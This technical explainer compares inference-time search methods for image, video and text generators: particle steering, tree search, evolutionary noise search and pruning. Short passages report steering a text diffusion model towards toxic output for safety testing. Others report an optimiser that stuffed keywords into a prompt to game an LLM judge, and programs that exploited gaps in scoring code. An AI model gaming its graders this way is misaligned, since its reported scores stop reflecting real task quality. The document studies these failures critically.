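Singhal and colleagues' Feynman-Kac steering is a general form of SMC for diffusion models, named after the mathematics of reweighted random processes. It needs only scores from the reward model, not gradients, so it also works with discrete text. For images, they ran Stable Diffusion for 100 steps with four particles and resampled every 20 steps, since neighbouring steps differ little. They used ImageReward to score the predicted clean images, set the temperature to 0.1, and returned the finished image with the highest score.

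They also changed the weights. ImageReward's scores stop at 2, so a particle that reaches 2 early can't improve and gets no extra weight under the rule based on changes. Their "max" rule weights each particle by its best estimate so far, and the last step divides out the surplus weight. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the max rule raised the particles' average score on GenEval, a benchmark of whether pictures match their prompts, from 0.578 to 0.616, but it could also make the particles more alike.

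| Generator | One picture | Best-of-4 | Steering, 4 particles | Fine-tuned on preferences, one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.467 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.581 |

The table gives GenEval scores for the best of the four pictures. With steering, the 0.8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores higher than a single picture from the 2.6-billion-parameter XL model, and takes 9.1 seconds instead of 11.5. But best-of-4 also scores higher than the larger model, and provides 90% of steering's improvement on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Resampling during generation adds only about 0.01.

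Steering helps far more when the target is rare. To test whether it could expose dangerous behaviour, the team steered MDLM, a text diffusion model, towards toxic language. A classifier labelled 0.3% of the model's ordinary outputs as toxic, compared with 3.7% of outputs chosen by best-of-8 and 53.4% of those steered with eight particles. Steering can build on a partial output that is likely to become toxic, whereas best-of-8 can only choose toxic text if one of its eight complete samples contains it.

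Estimating the reward from 16 sampled completions per particle instead of 4 raised the figure to 64.7%. On a second classifier that the search hadn't used, the same change raised it only from 48.3% to 51.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain on the search's own classifier did not carry over.

### When there are only a few particles

Sequential Monte Carlo is guaranteed to converge to the tilted distribution only as the number of particles, K, grows large. The early rounds decide which starts survive, but their reward estimates are the least accurate. With thousands of particles, a bad early estimate does little harm, because some copies of most good starts survive. With four, one estimate that is too low may delete the best start, and later, more accurate scores can't bring it back.

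Variety also disappears by chance. Even if four particles always had equal weights, four rounds of random resampling would leave all of them descended from the same starting particle 45% of the time. Unequal weights make this more likely. The finished pictures then tend to share a layout and differ in details, because the layout forms early. *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman-Kac steering* (2025) describes the same trade-off for proteins, where stronger selection towards high rewards leaves a less diverse set of particles.

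One precaution is to resample only when the weights are very uneven. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared chances. It ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to K, when all weights are equal. A common rule is to resample only if it falls below K/2. For the bicycle pictures in the first round it is about 2.5, so under this rule the software would have kept all four pictures and carried their weights forward.

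### Tempering, and the claim to avoid overoptimisation

Another response is to rely on the reward less while the estimates are poor. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, multiply the estimated reward by a factor c that rises from 0 at the start of generation to 1. The target at each step is then

π_t(x_t) ∝ p_t(x_t) · e^(c · r̂(x_t)/λ)

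where p_t is the generator's own distribution at that noise level and r̂ is the score of the predicted clean image. With c = 0.1, the four bicycle pictures in the first round would have had chances of 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, so an early error would have cost little. After n steps, c is (1 + γ)^n − 1, up to a maximum of 1. With γ = 0.008 it reaches 1 after about 90 steps.

The method also uses the reward's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the estimated score fastest. Each denoising step moves a particle a little in that direction. The weight then corrects for the push:

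weight = [generator's probability of the step / steered sampler's probability of the step] × e^(change in c · r̂/λ)

If the gradient pushes a particle to a state the generator would hardly ever reach, the first factor is small and resampling tends to remove the particle. The reward must be differentiable, so for other rewards the method has to learn a differentiable substitute.

Kim and colleagues prove that the sampler converges to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, and that tempering never raises their upper bound on the variance of its estimates. When they searched for high LAION aesthetic scores with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 4 or 8 tempered particles achieved both high aesthetic scores and high ImageReward, whereas even 32 particles without tempering ended up with low ImageReward.

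To test the claim in the paper's title, the team searched for pictures with a high aesthetic score or PickScore, then checked their HPSv2, ImageReward and variety. Models fine-tuned on the target score generally did well on it and poorly on the checks. Methods that used gradients without resampling did the reverse, and the tempered sampler did well on both. In another experiment, the team allowed only 1,024 queries to the aesthetic scorer. The sampler's aesthetic score was 6.77, compared with 6.88 for a fine-tuning method called SEIKO, but its ImageReward was 1.25, compared with −0.31 for SEIKO.

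This is good evidence that the sampler overoptimises less than fine-tuning does, but weaker evidence that it avoids overoptimisation altogether. HPSv2 and ImageReward are also learned scorers and may share mistakes with PickScore, and the paper's only check against human preference is a set of example pictures. The convergence result limits search pressure, as it does for soft best-of-N, because more particles only bring the outputs closer to a fixed distribution. But that distribution depends on the choice of λ. If λ is so low that the tilted distribution favours outputs that exploit the reward model, even a perfect sampler will return those outputs.

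### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo for text

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, showed how to use SMC when the only reward comes at the end of a text. Earlier work on language models had used information from just a few tokens ahead. Zhao et al.'s target is the language model's distribution multiplied by a function φ of the whole text. Setting φ = e^(r/λ) gives the tilted distribution. If φ is 1 for positive book reviews and 0 for all other texts, the target contains only positive book reviews.

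A twist function ψ assigns a number to each unfinished text. After each new token, a particle's weight is the new value of ψ divided by the old one. The best possible ψ is the average of φ over continuations sampled from the language model. For the tilted distribution, this average is e^(V/λ).

Suppose a review begins "The plot was slow" and the model would end it positively 20% of the time. The next word is either "but", with probability 0.2, which raises the chance of a positive ending to 60%, or "and", with probability 0.8, which lowers it to 10%. A particle that continues with "but" gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and one that continues with "and" gets 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

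Using ψ when choosing the word is more efficient. If the software multiplies each word's probability by its ψ and rescales, the chance of "but" rises from 20% to 60%. Every particle then has a weight of 1, and no resampling is necessary. This is practical because a transformer can produce ψ for every possible next token in one pass. Learned values of ψ are never exact, so the particles still need weights to correct for the errors.

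To train ψ, Zhao and colleagues raise its value on the beginnings of texts from the target distribution and lower it on beginnings that the current ψ favours too much. They chose a training objective that penalises ψ for missing good beginnings, since resampling would discard those permanently. They collect texts from the target by rejection sampling if the language model produces them often enough. Otherwise they run SMC with the current ψ and weight the finished texts by the true φ. The last step of SMC always uses the true φ, so a bad ψ raises the number of particles needed but doesn't change the distribution that the method converges to.

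The same work provides a way to check whether K is large enough. Multiplying the average weights from each round gives an estimate of the normalising constant Z. The average logarithm of this estimate is a lower bound on log Z. With one exact sample from the target, a modified run gives an upper bound. The gap between these bounds limits the KL divergence between the sampler's outputs and the target, so a small gap shows that the sampler is accurate. Zhao and colleagues used twisted SMC to elicit undesirable text for safety testing, write reviews of varied sentiment and fill gaps in text.

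Later work has moved to diffusion language models, which refine all positions of a text in parallel. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) treats steering these models and steering image generators as the same problem, with different kinds of particles. Diffusion language models predict the whole text at each step, so an ordinary reward model can score the prediction. When Singhal and colleagues steered MDLM towards grammatical sentences, a classifier's acceptability score rose from 28.9 to 69.8 with four particles, compared with 59.4 for best-of-4.

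### Beam search and tree search

Unlike SMC, where particles compete with one another, beam search on a value function looks ahead from a single unfinished output. At each step, it draws k possible next states from the generator, estimates the value of each and continues from the best. The 2024 method soft value-based decoding works this way in the version Singhal and colleagues describe. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) notes that the method requires training a value function for each model, although scoring the predicted clean output can replace this function. Uehara and colleagues used this kind of search on Stable Diffusion and found that aesthetic scores kept rising as they increased k.

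Beam search never returns to a rejected branch, and at every step it discards the evaluations of the other k − 1 states. Diffusion Tree Sampling, by Jain and colleagues, keeps these evaluations. It treats denoising as a tree in which each node is a noisy image and each branch is a possible next step. The algorithm walks down from the root, choosing branches at random but favouring those with high estimated values. At some node it adds a new branch, runs the generator from there to a finished image and scores the result. It then updates the value of every node on the path.

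For example, suppose two runs through a node have finished with scores of 1.0 and 0.2. At λ = 0.5, the node's estimated soft value is 0.75. If a third run scores 0.1, the estimate drops to 0.61, and later runs will choose that node less often. The reward model scores only finished images, not blurry intermediate ones, and later runs can correct an early mistake. As the number of runs grows, the sampled outputs converge to the tilted distribution.

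The number of branches allowed at a node grows with the number of visits, so the search concentrates on promising regions. The walks depend on one another, which makes the method harder to run in parallel than SMC, though the software can process nodes at the same noise level together. Drawing another output from a finished tree requires no network passes, but drawing many more outputs than the tree contains produces repeats. Jain and colleagues report that the method matches best-of-N with up to five times less compute when searching for a single high-reward picture or text.

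### Sampling from a distribution or finding a maximum

These methods can be used to sample from the tilted distribution or to find a single high-scoring output. Someone who wants twenty varied pictures, or a fair sample of the ways a model can fail, needs outputs in the tilted distribution's proportions, but a high score may be enough for someone who wants one picture. A method that finds high-scoring outputs can still fail to sample in the right proportions, as Jain and colleagues showed in tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They used a classifier's log-probability for the requested class as the reward, and real photographs of that class as the reference for correct samples. FID measures the distance between the generated and real images, so lower is better.

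| Method | Average reward | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMC with reward gradients | −0.046 | 0.469 | 0.487 |
| SMC | −0.102 | 0.487 | 0.313 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | −0.305 | 0.542 | 0.195 |
| SMC with gradients and tempering | −0.584 | 0.530 | 0.241 |

The method with the highest reward had the lowest diversity and matched the real photographs worst. Its particles had collapsed onto a few kinds of picture. Tempering lowered the average reward but brought SMC much closer to the target, which supports Kim and colleagues' case for tempering.

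In theory, Feynman-Kac steering is a sampling method, but the settings Singhal and colleagues use for images come close to maximising the reward. At a temperature of 0.1, a particle whose estimate is 0.5 higher than another's gets 148 times the weight, and the system returns only the highest-scoring particle. They describe soft value-based decoding as using the zero-temperature limit.

Diffusion Tree Search, the variant of Diffusion Tree Sampling for maximising reward, always follows the branch with the highest sum of soft value and a bonus for rarely tried branches. Jain and colleagues compared it with Feynman-Kac steering on prompts naming common animals, using the LAION aesthetic score as the reward. Steering reached higher scores, but its pictures were visibly overoptimised on every prompt, while those from tree search still matched the prompts. The researchers suggest that an output's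 very high score adds little to soft values if the generator would almost never produce that output.

Whether that holds depends on the temperature, λ. Suppose every ending of one branch scores 0.8, while the endings of another score 0.2, except for one in a thousand that the reward model mistakenly scores 2.0. At λ = 0.5, the second branch has a soft value of 0.22, so the search avoids it. At λ = 0.1, its soft value is 1.31, so the search moves towards the mistakenly scored output.

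## How does evolutionary search find better outputs?

Evolutionary search changes candidates that scored well, scores the results, and repeats this for many rounds. It uses the scores to decide both which candidates to keep and what to try next. Best-of-N and most particle methods draw outputs from the reference generator and use the scores only to decide which to keep.

For images, the usual thing to change is the noise vector. With a deterministic sampler, a picture's score for a given prompt depends only on its noise vector z:

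R(z) = r(G(z))

Here G is the generator and r is the reward model. The search treats R as a black box: it submits noise vectors and reads scores, without needing gradients or access to the network's weights.

Slightly changing a good noise vector helps only if similar vectors produce pictures of similar quality. In *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) projected the noise vectors of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1-dev onto a plane and coloured each point by its picture's ImageReward score. Nearby points tended to have similar scores.

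### Zero-order search

The simplest version is zero-order search, which Ma, Tong and colleagues run as follows:

1. Draw a random noise vector, called the pivot.
2. Pick N noise vectors at a fixed distance from the pivot.
3. Generate a picture from each one and score it.
4. Make the highest-scoring one the new pivot and return to step 2.

"Zero-order" means the search uses the function's values but not its gradient. Comparing the neighbours shows roughly which direction raises the score. A larger number of neighbours, N, makes each move more accurate, and a larger distance covers the space faster. With four neighbours, each round on FLUX.1-dev takes 120 network passes, so a budget of 2,880 passes allows 24 rounds.

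Ma, Tong and colleagues noticed that random search quickly overfits to the verifier's biases because it can choose from the whole noise space. They hoped that small moves from a random starting point, or pivot, would reduce this risk. But a search with one pivot can settle on the best picture nearby and miss much better ones elsewhere.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm works on many noise vectors at once.

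1. Draw a population of random noise vectors.
2. Generate a picture from each one and score it.
3. Selection: choose parents, favouring high scores. In tournament selection, the software picks a few members at random and makes the best of them a parent.
4. Crossover: combine two parents into a child. Uniform crossover copies each number from one parent or the other at random.
5. Mutation: add a little random noise to the child.
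6. Return to step 2 with the children as the new population.

Suppose the parent noise vectors are (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 0.1) and (1.5, 0.4, −0.6, −0.9). Uniform crossover might take the first and last numbers from the first parent and the others from the second, giving (0.3, 0.4, −0.6, 0.1). Mutation might then change this to (0.2, 0.5, −0.6, 0.2). The actual noise vector for a standard Stable Diffusion 1.5 picture has 16,384 numbers.

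### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy keeps and improves a search distribution from one round to the next, rather than a population. This distribution is usually a Gaussian with mean μ and spread σ.

1. Draw K noise vectors, z_i = μ + σ · ε_i, where each ε_i is a vector of standard Gaussian numbers.
2. Generate a picture from each one and score it.
3. Move μ towards the draws that scored above average and away from those that scored below. Many versions also adjust σ.
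4. Return to step 1.

Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, give a common formula for the direction of the move:

g = 1/((K − 1) · σ) · Σ (R_i − R̄) · ε_i

R_i is the score of draw i and R̄ is the average score. For a single coordinate with σ = 0.1, suppose four draws have ε values of 1.0, 0.2, −0.5 and −0.7 and scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The formula, which estimates the gradient using only scores, gives g = 1.9, so the mean of that coordinate should increase.

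### Why the noise must stay on a thin shell

A vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers nearly always has a length close to √d. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, √d is 128, and the length has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Almost all the noise vectors the generator normally starts from therefore lie in a thin shell around the origin.

A search that leaves the shell gives the network inputs unlike those it was trained on, and it can make large errors on them. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, blame this for some failures of their method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which follows the reward's gradient back through the sampler. When they maximised brightness for the prompt "black duck", the duck was white after 50 steps. The objective is partly responsible, because a white duck is brighter. But when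 they added a penalty for improbable noise, the pictures matched their prompts better throughout the run.

A noise vector can have the right length and still be atypical. For example, a vector made entirely of ones has a length of exactly 128, but its numbers average 1, whereas the average for random noise is nearly always within 0.03 of zero. Tang and colleagues' penalty therefore checks the average and the correlations between parts of the vector, then repeats the check after shuffling the numbers.

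Simple ways of changing noise vectors soon leave the shell. Averaging two random parents gives a child with a length of about 91. Adding noise with a spread of 0.1 to every number lengthens the vector by about 0.5%, and doing so 15 times gives a length of about 137, which is 13 standard deviations too long. He and colleagues avoid this by shrinking the parent before they add noise:

child = √(1 − β²) · parent + β · ε

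The variance of each number stays at 1, because (1 − β²) + β² = 1.

Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* that uniform crossover also preserves the Gaussian distribution. Each of the child's numbers comes from one of two independent standard Gaussian vectors, so it is a standard Gaussian number, independent of the others. The proof assumes parents drawn at random, so it doesn't strictly apply after selection, which favours some vectors. But crossover never creates new values, so it can't shrink the vector as averaging does.

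The second approach keeps the original noise vector z fixed and searches for a matrix A to multiply it by. After each update, the software factors A into an orthonormal matrix Q and a second matrix (a QR decomposition), and multiplies z by Q alone. This can rotate or reflect z but doesn't change its length. The extra matrix calculations take time.

Evolution strategies also need a careful start. Jajal and colleagues centred the initial distribution on one random noise vector and gave it a small spread. They found that if the search started from the generator's own noise distribution, with a mean of zero and a spread of 1, a few updates to the mean and spread were enough to move the samples off the shell. The narrower start kept the pictures good but confined the search to one region at first, whereas a genetic algorithm starts with vectors from all over the shell.

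### How well it works on images

Jajal and colleagues tested these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts that test skills such as counting and combining objects. CoSyNE is a genetic algorithm, and SNES and PGPE are evolution strategies. Each method ran for 15 steps with a population of 16, except DNO, which refined a single noise vector. The table gives averages over the prompts.

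| Method | Best ImageReward | Median ImageReward | Best CLIP score | Best HPSv2 | Smallest file (kB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1.41 | 0.38 | 37.1 | 0.301 | 66.9 |
| Zero-order search | 1.46 | 0.97 | 37.6 | 0.304 | 53.3 |
| DNO (population of one) | 0.71 | – | 26.2 | 0.286 | 94.6 |
| CoSyNE, noise | 1.61 | 1.38 | 38.8 | 0.310 | 39.5 |
| SNES, noise | 1.39 | 0.78 | 38.1 | 0.300 | 71.3 |
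| PGPE, noise | 1.26 | 0.92 | 37.1 | 0.299 | 88.3 |
| CoSyNE, transformation | 1.53 | 1.23 | 38.4 | 0.307 | 38.7 |
| SNES, transformation | 1.34 | 0.94 | 37.4 | 0.300 | 57.8 |
| PGPE, transformation | 1.28 | 0.88 | 36.9 | 0.300 | 18.3 |

CoSyNE, a genetic algorithm, did best on the three measures of picture quality, but neither evolution strategy beat random search on best ImageReward. The results therefore support using CoSyNE for short runs more than using evolutionary search in general. They also show only how well each method maximises the score it searched with, because the team did not ask people which pictures they preferred.

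CoSyNE beats random search by 0.20 on the best picture in the population and by 1.00 on the median picture. Random search has a low median because it draws each batch afresh, without using the scores of earlier batches. The median matters to someone who wants sixteen good pictures, but CoSyNE's sixteen often look alike. In runs of 50 steps, the spread of scores within CoSyNE's population started high and then collapsed, sooner with larger tournaments. SNES kept a moderate spread and continued to improve, though it needed more than 15 steps to overtake zero-order search.

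The comparison with DNO is weak evidence about the value of gradients, because DNO tried only 15 noise vectors for each prompt while the other methods tried 240. Its CLIP score was below even random search's median of 32.9. Jajal and colleagues concede that gradient-based methods will reach higher scores given enough time. Evolutionary search has the advantage in short runs and when memory is limited, because it doesn't have to compute gradients through the generator. DNO ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU when it processed 16 images at once.

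The size of the gain also depends on the generator. On a second set of prompts, CoSyNE raised the best ImageReward from random search's 1.49 to 1.69 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 1.72 to 1.82 on Stable Diffusion 3. On a version of PixArt-α that generates pictures in very few steps, CoSyNE raised it only from 1.67 to 1.69, and neither SNES nor PGPE improved it significantly. Stable Diffusion 3 started closer to ImageReward's upper limit of about 2 and still gained 0.10, so the limit doesn't explain PixArt-α's smaller gain. Jajal and colleagues suspect that the few-step training makes the noise space harder to search, but they did not test this.

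The file-size column shows that a search can meet its objective with images that do not match the prompt. PGPE with transformations produced files averaging 18.3 kB, less than half the size of CoSyNE's, but many were plain or single-coloured pictures without the things requested in the prompt. Orthonormal transformations kept the noise on the shell throughout, so keeping the noise vector typical does not guarantee a picture that matches the prompt.

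### Evolving half-finished pictures and videos

EvoSearch, which He and colleagues developed, applies evolution to half-finished pictures as well as to the starting noise. It first runs the genetic steps on noise vectors, keeping a few of the best (the "elites") unchanged and mutating the rest. It then moves to a later denoising step and mutates the stored half-finished pictures of good candidates. These are no longer pure Gaussian noise, so the shrinking formula doesn't apply. Instead, EvoSearch adds as much noise as a stochastic sampler would at that step. Later generations take less computation because the early denoising steps are already done.

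EvoSearch finishes every picture before scoring it, while most particle methods score a prediction of the finished picture. EvoSearch becomes best-of-N if it evolves nothing after the starting noise, and a particle method if it neither mutates candidates nor searches over the starting noise.

He et al. also tested the method on videos, using the learned scorer VideoReward to guide the search. They graded the results on measures the search had not used, covering movement, match to the prompt, realism of people, composition, physics and aesthetics. The table gives the averages.

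| Method | Wan 1.3B | HunyuanVideo 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 46.59 | 47.58 |
| Best-of-N | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Particle sampling | 45.39 | 44.55 |
| EvoSearch | 48.71 | 49.48 |

EvoSearch was the only method that raised the average score on both generators, but some individual scores fell. On Wan, EvoSearch lowered the physics score from 64.4 to 57.5, and best-of-N lowered it to 56.1. Human annotators gave EvoSearch higher win rates than the other two search methods for visual quality, motion, match to the prompt and overall quality.

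EvoSearch also produced more varied images. When He and colleagues generated ten images for each of ten prompts, the average distance between the images' CLIP vectors was 1.34 for EvoSearch, 0.94 for particle sampling and 0.62 for best-of-N. This is consistent with the collapse in CoSyNE, because Jajal and colleagues measured the spread of scores within one population, and images with different content can have the same score.

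### Rewriting and recombining text

Random noise is a poor way to mutate text. *Satori-SWE* (2025), which applies evolutionary search to software repairs, notes that random changes to code often break its syntax or leave variables undefined, so it uses a language model to write the mutations. A language model can also combine candidates. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) argues that combining them reaches answers that are hard to reach by extending one text at a time.

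Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, used this approach for tasks such as planning a five-day trip on a budget. Their method, Mind Evolution, works as follows:

1. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes several plans independently.
2. A program checks each plan against the constraints, and returns a score and a written list of faults.
3. The software selects up to five parents at random, favouring high scores.
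4. The model, prompted to act as a critic, analyses the parents' faults. Prompted to act as the author, it then writes a new plan based on the parents and the criticism.
5. The model criticises and rewrites the new plan a few more times, and the results join the population.

Four populations evolve in parallel and exchange their best plans, which helps keep the plans varied. The search stops at the first valid plan or after ten generations, with at most 800 plans in total.

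A program computed the score by checking the stated rules, and Lee and colleagues left learned scorers to future work. Both methods were limited to 800 plans on the 180 validation problems of TravelPlanner. Mind Evolution solved 95.6% of them with an average of 174 model calls, while Best-of-N solved 55.6% with an average of 472.

Much of this gain came from the written feedback. Without the feedback or the critic, and with simpler prompts and exchanges between populations, the evolutionary method solved only 46.1%, less than best-of-N. Some rules, such as returning to the city of departure, are not in the task description, so the model can learn them only from the list of faults. Best-of-N does not give the model this list, and a learned reward model that returns a single number would not supply the information either.

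Evolutionary search may also not need a population. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a method that keeps only the best program found so far, samples 64 or 512 edits of it from a language model, and replaces it if an edit scores at least as well. The method found a way to pack 26 circles into a square with radii totalling 2.635983, slightly better than the 2.635863 achieved by Google's more elaborate AlphaEvolve. On another mathematical problem in the paper, adding more parents, separate populations or measures to promote diversity gave no significant improvement. Although these scores were also exact, the team had to add checks to the scoring code after some programs exploited gaps in it.

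When another model supplies the score, this kind of search can optimise wording instead of substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote the prompt for a defect-finding system. The judge model that graded the system's explanations heavily weighted certain keywords, so the optimiser changed the prompt to wrap every explanation in standard text full of them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

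### Why the best-of-N formulas no longer apply

Evolutionary search uses the scores from earlier rounds to produce new candidates, whereas best-of-N can draw all its candidates before scoring any of them. As a result, the number of candidates no longer determines how strongly the search optimises against the reward model.

Random search and CoSyNE each generated 240 pictures per prompt in Jajal and colleagues' DrawBench test. Random search is best-of-240, so its KL divergence from the reference generator is 4.5 nats, and it can make a picture at most 240 times as likely as it is under that generator. These figures don't apply to CoSyNE because its later pictures are not independent draws from the generator.

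A series of small improvements can reach outputs that independent draws would almost never find. Suppose a good picture needs three features, each of which appears independently in one picture in a hundred. Best-of-N needs about a million draws on average to get all three in one picture. If each feature raises the score and small changes preserve the features already found, a step-by-step search needs about 300. Under the same conditions, the search can accumulate three mistakes just as quickly if each raises a faulty reward model's score.

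The pressure in an evolutionary search also depends on the number of rounds, the tournament size and the mutation size. Staying on the shell doesn't limit the KL divergence, because the search could return nearly the same vector every time and that vector could still look typical. Wahi notes that, similarly, limiting a prompt's length during revision gives no useful numerical limit on how far the outputs move.

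Kim, Kim and Ye restore a limit on the KL divergence by replacing the repeated search with a trained network that corrects the noise vector in one step. In a small test, searching separately for each sample took 960 runs of the generator and reached average rewards of 0.90 and 0.83 under two conditions. The trained network reached 0.84 and 0.86 with a single correction. The method adds random noise of spread σ to each correction and rescales the result to the original vector's length. The KL divergence is at most the average squared length of the correction divided by 2σ², so penalising large corrections during training can keep the divergence small.

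## Which search method gains most for the same compute?

Pruning has performed best for finding one good image. It stops generating weak candidates early, so it can start more candidates than best-of-N with the same compute. Most of the more complex image methods do no better than best-of-N on the same budget, and several raise the proxy reward while making images match their prompts less well. For text, methods that score partial answers have beaten best-of-N on mathematics and programming problems.

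### What a fair comparison needs

Most image studies give each method the same NFE, which doesn't count the compute used for scoring. Scoring an unfinished picture requires decoding the generator's compressed representation into pixels and then running the reward model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, timed one step for 16 pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Denoising took 0.24 seconds, while decoding and scoring took 0.92 seconds. A method that scores at every step would take nearly five times as long as best-of-N at the same NFE. Scoring at only four steps out of 100 adds about 14%.

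A large scorer can take more than half as long as the generator. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) uses an image model that takes 0.8 seconds per picture. ImageReward scores a picture in 0.025 seconds, but the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision takes 0.5 seconds.

*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) counts reward evaluations instead, which distorts the comparison in a different way. Its zero-order search runs 20 rounds of ten noise vectors, so it makes 200 evaluations and generates 200 pictures. SMC that scores ten particles at each of 20 steps also makes 200 evaluations but generates only ten pictures.

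Wall-clock time includes everything but depends on the hardware. With enough GPUs, best-of-240 takes little longer than generating one picture. A genetic algorithm that generates 240 pictures in 15 rounds takes at least 15 times as long as generating one, because each round needs the previous round's scores.

A fair comparison also requires methods with the same aim. When Kim and colleagues averaged ImageReward over all four pictures in a batch, SMC scored 0.64 and their own method 0.51. When they counted only the best picture, their method scored 0.89 and SMC 0.83. SMC's four pictures were also much less varied, with a diversity score of 0.155, compared with 0.224 for their method and 0.313 for ordinary sampling.

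Finally, search methods should be judged on a measure they did not optimise. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) compared best-of-N with a tree search called DSearch on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DSearch achieved a higher ImageReward, 0.78 against 0.66, but people judged that 51% of its pictures matched their prompts, against 59% for best-of-N.

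### Pruning against the alternatives

DSearch was one of seven alternatives to best-of-N in that study. Each had enough compute to generate four full pictures and used ImageReward to guide the search. The pruning method starts with eight noise vectors, keeps the best four after 25% of the steps and the best two after 50%. This uses the compute of 8 × ¼ + 4 × ¼ + 2 × ½ = 4 full pictures. The extra decoding and scoring made pruning 13% slower than best-of-4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5% slower on the much larger Stable Diffusion 3.5.

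On GenEval, which grades pictures with object detectors, only pruning and a breadth-first search beat best-of-N on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, and no method beat it on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Three methods, including DSearch, scored higher than best-of-N on ImageReward, the proxy reward, but lower on GenEval when used with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Guimarães and Perona also asked 249 people whether the pictures matched their prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 62.4% of pictures made with pruning were judged to match, compared with 59.4% for best-of-N. The shares were 71.3% and 68.2% on XL, and 84.1% and 83.1% on 3.5. The difference on 3.5 is about five prompts out of 553, with one picture per prompt, so it could easily be chance.

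Yu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*, which tested FLUX.1-dev with enough compute to generate six full pictures. Best-of-6 raised the average ImageReward from 0.99 to 1.39. Searching for better noise near the best vector so far reached 1.31, and the versions of SMC reached between 1.33 and 1.37. Yu and colleagues' system reached 1.68. It halves the number of candidates after every 20% of the steps, so it can start with about 15 candidates for the same compute.

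Besides pruning, that system pushes the candidates apart early in generation to make them more varied, and it uses a reward model retrained on unfinished pictures to predict the scores of the finished ones. In a separate test, pruning alone scored 1.58, compared with 1.53 for the best existing method, and adding the retrained reward model raised this to 1.82. All these figures are ImageReward scores, and ImageReward also guided the search, so they show that the system optimises that reward well but not that people prefer its pictures.

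### Steering every candidate towards the best one

Best-of-N guidance, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, uses partial scores without deleting any particles. At up to four steps, the software predicts each particle's finished picture and scores the predictions. It then adds a correction to the denoising direction of every particle except the leader:

s · (x̂_best − x̂_i) / σ_t²

Here x̂_i is particle i's predicted picture, x̂_best is the prediction with the highest score, σ_t is the noise level and s sets the strength. The method needs no reward gradients and no extra passes through the generator.

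Kim and colleagues compared their method with plain best-of-N and Feynman-Kac steering, a form of SMC, on the GenEval prompts. They tested two generators, two samplers, and batches of two, three and four, and scored each combination on three measures, giving 36 comparisons. Their method came first or tied for first in 29: 11 of 12 on ImageReward, which guided the search, all 12 on CLIPScore, and 6 of 12 on GenEval.

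With two particles, SMC's results are identical to those of plain best-of-N, so these comparisons are of little use for judging SMC. The results probably match because the software resamples only when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles, which cannot happen with two.

The clearest gain was on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a stochastic sampler and four particles, where GenEval rose from 0.525 with plain best-of-N to 0.555. On Stable Diffusion XL with a deterministic sampler, plain best-of-N had the higher GenEval score at every batch size. The gain also depended on the scorer, since pictures selected when HPSv2 or HPSv3 guided the search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored slightly lower on GenEval than those from plain best-of-N.

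Methods that follow the reward's gradient did worse in the same study. One of them, universal guidance, raised the average ImageReward of four pictures from 0.00 to 0.33 but lowered the GenEval score from 0.426 to 0.355. It took 58 seconds instead of 7 and used three times as much memory.

### Beam search in visual autoregressive models

Some image models generate a picture as a sequence of tokens, as language models do with text. Riise and colleagues used Infinity, which builds a picture in 13 passes, each adding a finer scale. Their beam search keeps three partial pictures. At each scale, it generates five continuations of each, completes all 15, and keeps the three continuations whose finished pictures score highest.

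Over 13 scales this makes 195 finished pictures. Random search needs 2,535 passes for that many. Beam search needs 1,365, 54% as many, because new continuations reuse the scales already generated. On the DrawBench prompts, beam search reached an ImageReward of 1.59, compared with 1.48 for random search with 195 pictures and 1.52 with 390. The gain was smaller on T2I-CompBench++, which has its own graders for properties such as colour, shape and counting. There, beam search beat random search by at most 0.03 in any category, on a scale from 0 to 1.

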